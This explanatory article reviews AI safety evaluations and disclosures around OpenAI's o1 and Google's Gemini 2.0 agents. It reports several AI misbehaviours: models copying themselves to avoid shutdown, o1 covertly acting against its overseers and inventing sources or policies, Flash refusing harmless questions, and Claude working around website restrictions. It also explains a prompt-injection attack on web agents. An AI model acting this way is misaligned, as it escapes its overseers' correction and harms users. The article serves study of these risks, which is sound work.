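Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew up a list of possible tripwire capabilities. They include helping a non-expert make and release a chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. A good tripwire needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and either a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might appear relatively soon.

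Karnofsky suggested using "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could realistically run, to tell whether a model has reached a tripwire. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but it comes much closer to the real danger than multiple-choice questions. A model could still fail because the testers didn't draw out its full abilities. The test is most useful when a model passes, because the company can't easily dismiss the result as an artefact of an unrealistic exam.

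In *AI #94*, Mowshowitz supported the approach but feared some of the tripwires would trip too late. If a model can already "dramatically accelerate" AI research, the next model may arrive before anyone has put safeguards in place, so he wanted an earlier warning for that ability. More generally, he thought a company that waits until it is confident a danger is present is relying on luck. He also saw no reason to leave out abilities that seemed distant, since nobody can predict the order they will appear in and listing one too early does little harm. His point about AI research is the strongest, because that ability shortens the time available to respond to all the others.

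### Self-replication

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper from the same week, tested whether two models with published weights, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, could make a running copy of themselves. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%, *AI #94* reports. The paper also found that the models could copy themselves to avoid shutdown or make a chain of copies. It contrasted these results with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest risk level for self-replication for their own, more capable models.

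Mowshowitz pointed out that the contrast is unfair. Llama and Qwen already had access to their own weights, while a model like o1 would first have to get its weights out of OpenAI's computers, which is the hard part. After that, starting a copy is fairly simple engineering. The researcher David Manheim added that the models had also received code and instructions for the deployment. He thought the results were correct but significantly overstated.

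The experiment also falls far short of OpenAI's critical level for autonomy. To reach that level by replicating, a model would have to survive and make a profit in the wild with minimal human instruction. Copying itself on a computer that researchers have prepared is one of the easier parts. The paper is better evidence about models with published weights, since anyone can give such a model the same instructions and more computers, and the developer cannot recall it.

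### Does role-play make the results meaningless?

Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI, found that o1 sometimes covertly acted against the wishes of the people in charge of it to achieve a goal. Many people dismissed this as role-play, arguing that the researchers had in effect asked o1 to behave like a sociopath.

Mowshowitz replied in *AI #94* that a language model is always playing a role, and that its actions are still real even if, for example, it copies a file because it is playing a villain. He expected people to create such situations constantly, some on purpose and many by accident, for instance by telling an agent to make as much money as possible. He argued that as models improve, in more situations they will see deception as the best way to reach a goal.

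That is a good answer to the claim that such tests mean nothing, but it does not show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had some evidence on this from an automated monitor that read o1's chains of thought and flagged 0.17% of responses as deceptive. In about half of these, o1 had left something out because of a policy it had made up. In others it invented sources, mostly when a user wanted references and it had no way to look them up. The monitor found no case in which o1 deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

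The figure is only partly reassuring, because the monitor can detect only what a model writes down. Mowshowitz noted that people often learn to deceive without telling themselves they are about to lie. He still thought o1 was probably not dangerous in this way.

### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced the framework's levels to high and critical and removed persuasion, one of the two categories in which OpenAI had rated o1 medium. It left persuasion to usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which its *Preparedness Framework* sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old critical level, a model able to talk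 almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Such a model seems capable of severe harm.

The uncertainty over o1 pro arose again with its successor, o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025 without its own system card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that if the company had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it should have said so.

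OpenAI did say so two months later, with GPT-5. It explained that GPT-5 pro was the same model with extra computation running in parallel, and that it considered the ordinary version's results a strong proxy for the pro version's. The exception was biology, where the model was close to the high threshold and OpenAI tested the pro version separately. This policy is reasonable as long as OpenAI recognises when a model is close to a threshold. Extra computation makes a model more reliable, as it did for o1 pro, and reliability matters a great deal to a novice who has to get every step right.

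Disclosure has since become partly a legal matter. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models these rules cover, OpenAI now records its risk assessments in formal reports as well as publishing system cards. The framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers persuasion again, now called "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI describes this work as exploratory and has not set risk levels for it.

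For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI commits to updating a report if further training changes a model's abilities enough to undermine the original safety judgment. That would cover a case like o1's, if the final version had improved enough. But OpenAI also reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months. At those reviews, it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, a written exemption that accepts, in a limited form, Roon's excuse that progress was too fast.

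## Google's Gemini 2.0 and its agents

Google launched Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, six days after OpenAI released o1. The only new model the public could use that day was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the family's small, fast model. Google also opened an agent called Deep Research to paying subscribers and showed three others that only selected testers could try: Project Astra, Project Mariner and Jules.

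### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Flash accepts text, images, audio and video. Hassabis (2024) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that it could also produce speech and images, but that at first only early-access partners could use these features, while other developers got text output only. Google puts SynthID, an invisible watermark, in the images and audio that Flash generates.

Google trained Flash to use tools. It can run a Google search, execute code or call a function written by an outside developer, then use the result in its answer. Mowshowitz thought the lack of tool use was an important gap in o1. Basu Mallick and Korevec (2024) explained in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* that a new service, the Multimodal Live API, let an app stream a user's camera or screen to Flash during a spoken conversation in which the user could interrupt the model.

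According to Google, Flash was twice as fast as Gemini 1.5 Pro, its previous large model, and beat it on key benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives these scores, all percentages, for the version that Google released generally in February 2025, so the December version's scores may have differed a little.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenMath (unpublished competition-level maths) | 52.0 | 63.5 |
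| MATH (competition-style maths problems) | 86.5 | 90.9 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 65.9 | 71.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 29.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing Python code) | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| MRCR (understanding inputs of a million tokens) | 82.6 | 70.5 |

Flash was clearly better at maths and images, about equal in science and Python, and much worse with very long inputs. This is still a good result for a smaller model that runs twice as fast.

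Mowshowitz complained that Google's launch chart compared Flash only with Google's own model, on tests that Google had chosen. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than Flash on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. It was also much slower, so the two were not direct rivals, but a customer choosing between them would have wanted to see both sets of scores.

Google's Basu Mallick and Korevec wrote that an agent built on Flash scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, about three points more than o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the agent sampled hundreds of possible solutions, then chose the best using the software's existing tests and Gemini's evaluations. The score therefore depends heavily on this method, and a different model might have gained as much from it.

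Five days earlier Google had released another experimental model, Gemini-Exp-1206, which went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Flash came close to the top, which Mowshowitz found very impressive for its size. He thought Gemini-Exp-1206 was solid but couldn't think of a task for which he would choose it over the models he already used.

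Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)* gives a broader measure, an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Flash scores 135, only three points above Google's best model from September 2024, and ranked second among the 94 models Epoch tracked at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 133 but beat Flash on four of the five individual tests for which Epoch lists both, so a two-point gap is a poor guide to which model to use. Larger gaps are more informative. By October 2026 Flash had fallen to 147th of 253 models, and in November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

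Mowshowitz concluded that Flash was doing "a remarkably good impression" of much larger and more expensive models. He would never use it when Claude Sonnet was available, but he expected a model this cheap and fast to make new uses possible.

He was much harder on Google's communication, which he called "bizarrely bad". Google had not announced a price, and he found it hard to learn what the products could do without trying them. He singled out the opening note of *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, in which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the new generation was about making information "much more useful". That phrase could describe almost any Google product. His complaint is less fair to Google's post for developers, which explained the tools and the live streaming quite clearly.

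According to Roboflow's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp*, Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available on 5 February 2025, but text was still its only finished form of output. Roboflow no longer runs the experimental version and suggests Gemini 3.8 Flash instead.

Google also had several models that generate media. Imagen 3 made images from written descriptions. Veo 2 made video, and Google reported that people in a survey preferred its clips to Sora's by a wide margin. Genie 2, from the week before, turned a single image into a 3D world that a person or an AI agent could move around in.

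### The four agents

**Project Astra** is a voice assistant that answers questions about whatever the user points a phone's camera at. It can use Google Search, Maps and the image-recognition tool Lens. It could remember up to ten minutes of the current session and some of what the user had told it in earlier ones. Trusted testers used it on Android phones, and a small group was about to try it on prototype glasses. Everyone else could join a waiting list or use the live streaming in Google's AI Studio, which seemed to Mowshowitz close to the same thing.

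Google did not describe any actions that Astra's users had to approve. Astra needed approval steps less than the other agents did, because it mostly answered questions. Google was more concerned that people would share sensitive information by accident, and it let them delete their sessions. In 2025 Google brought camera and screen sharing to Gemini Live, the Gemini app's voice mode. Google was still developing live voice models in September 2026, when it updated their entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

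**Project Mariner** carried out the user's tasks in the Chrome browser. It read the page on the screen, including the text, images, forms and underlying code, then typed, scrolled and clicked. It could act only in the tab that the user had open. This stopped the user from doing anything else in the browser, as Mowshowitz noted, but it made the agent easy to watch. Mariner had to ask for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. Only trusted testers had access.

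Google reported that Mariner succeeded at 83.5% of tasks on WebVoyager, the best result to date for a single agent. The benchmark gives an agent tasks on real websites, such as finding a product or flight that meets certain conditions, and measures how many it completes. Mariner's score rose above 90% when it could explore several sequences of actions and abandon the bad ones. This is harder outside a test, because an agent can't take back a purchase or an email. Hassabis admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate.

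Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, and Mariner's website directed users to a newer product, Gemini Agent, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) gives two likely reasons. Mariner took frequent screenshots and had to interpret each one, which used a lot of computing power and led to mistakes such as choosing the wrong option. Users had also moved to agents such as Claude Code, which edit files and write programs directly. Google moved most of Mariner's features into Gemini Agent and the API.

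**Jules** is a coding agent. A developer assigns it a problem from a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Jules writes a plan, changes the necessary files and prepares a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the project. The developer can revise the plan along the way and decides whether to accept the code. Pull requests are a convenient point for human approval because programmers already use them to review each other's work, though a tired reviewer may approve code without reading it carefully.

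At launch, Jules worked with Python and JavaScript and was available only to a small group of testers. Google opened a public beta in May 2025. Jules left beta later that year, running on Gemini 2.5, after developers had used it to make more than 140,000 code improvements, according to meetpateltech in *Jules, Powered by Gemini 2.5, Launches Publicly with Enhanced Features*.

**Deep Research** was the only one of the four agents that ordinary customers could use immediately, and they needed a Gemini Advanced subscription. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro rather than Gemini 2.0. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, told users to select "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research". The user asks a question, and the agent proposes a research plan. Once the user has approved or revised the plan, the agent spends several minutes searching, reading, and searching again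 based on what it has found. It then writes a report with links to its sources.

Reviewers disagreed about how good these reports were. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had Deep Research gather information on natural gas generation from about 100 websites. He rated the result at about 85%, saw no factual errors and thought no other model could have come close. Mowshowitz found that it miscopied benchmark scores and treated 40.4% as higher than 62.1%. He also complained that it answered a precise question with a general report on roughly the same subject. A broad survey is much more useful for Ball's work, which often compares policies across all 50 American states, than for finding one particular fact.

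Jon Stokes, a technology writer, objected that Deep Research took material from hundreds of websites that paid to serve the pages and got nothing back. Mowshowitz replied that he had clicked through to a number of the sources and doubted he was the only one.

In March 2025 Google let everyone use Deep Research a few times a month for free and moved it to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its new reasoning model, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research is now available to everyone* reported. Google later moved Deep Research to Gemini 3.

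Mowshowitz approved of how slowly Google was releasing Astra, Mariner and Jules. He didn't mind the company rushing Flash into its search engine, but he thought agents called for more caution.

### Prompt injection

An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, some of whom may want to take control of it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and hopes that the agent will follow them. The attacker doesn't need to break into the user's computer. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of text, and may treat part of the page as a command. For example, if a user asks an agent to compare hotels, one hotel's page might contain invisible text that tells the agent to enter the user's personal details in a form.

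Google's main defence was to train Mariner to prioritise the user's instructions over any it found elsewhere, and to recognise potentially malicious ones. Hassabis wrote that Google was "working to ensure" this, but then wrote in the next sentence that it "prevents" users from being exposed to fraud. The second claim was hard to believe because Google gave no figures on how often attacks succeeded. Training can make attacks fail more often, but an attacker can keep changing the wording until one works.

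Mariner's other restrictions were useful because they did not depend on the model detecting an attack. An agent confined to one tab can reach less of the user's information, although that tab might be the user's email. A confirmation step would stop a fraudulent purchase if the user read the message before clicking, but the agent could still leak information through an action that Google had not classed as sensitive.

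Web agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Training an agent to ignore strangers' instructions would not have prevented this. Requiring a person's approval might have, but only if someone was there to give it, and companies want agents largely to free people for other work.

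### Google's safety disclosures

At launch, Google described its safety work without publishing any results. It said that an internal committee had reviewed the risks and that Gemini 2.0 had helped with red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) by generating tests and training data. Google also said it had worked with outside experts and performed "extensive risk assessments", but it did not name the experts or say whether Flash was close to any dangerous capability. Google had published nothing for Flash comparable to OpenAI's system card for o1, although many of the results in that card were for an earlier checkpoint.

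Google published the six-page model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 15 April 2025, 125 days after the launch and ten weeks after general release. In automated tests, Flash broke Google's content rules one percentage point less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro on text prompts, and 1.5 points more often on prompts that included an image. Google listed Flash's main safety limitations as its tone, which could be preachy, and its refusal of harmless questions, such as "Do I sound Italian?" Google also wrote that it had tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but gave no results, so readers could not learn from the card whether Flash could help someone build a weapon.

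By then Google was already facing criticism over a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released in late March without a model card. Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) summarises a TechCrunch story from 3 April, which noted that 2.0 Flash had no card either and that Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019. Google replied that 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release and would get a card when it became generally available. This was a weak excuse, since anyone could use 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, and it did not apply to 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available for two months.

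A model that stays experimental can also go without a model card permanently. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro, the successor to Gemini-Exp-1206, only as an experimental model, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards does not include one for it.

Google had made public promises about such reports. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cite pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as well as a G7 code of conduct. The White House pledge covered major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It almost certainly applied to 2.5 Pro, but less clearly to 2.0 Flash. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

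When a model card for 2.5 Pro did appear, it was also six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw evidence of a race to the bottom. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June and also covers 2.0 Flash, which had by then been in public use for six months.

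The passages Nolan and Kahn quote from the pledges set no deadline, so Google could argue that publishing a report late still fulfills the pledges. But a safety report is partly meant to let outsiders object before many people depend on a model, which isn't possible if the report comes out months later.

Google's reporting has since improved a great deal. In November 2025, Google published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities, organised around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company went further with Gemini 4 Argon, giving it first to cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). On 13 October, Google opened Argon to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and set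 out its safety work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It assesses whether Argon could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them, and whether Google could lose control of the model. For each of the three kinds of misuse, it includes a section on testing by independent outsiders. It also considers whether Argon can tell when it is being tested and whether it deliberately does badly, which would make a reassuring score worthless. Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though Argon was automating some parts of it.

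The Californian and EU reporting rules probably account for some of this improvement. Google still decides what to include, and a long report can describe poor tests. But people could read Google's reasons for releasing Argon the day it became available to everyone, whereas they had to wait four months for a six-page document on 2.0 Flash.
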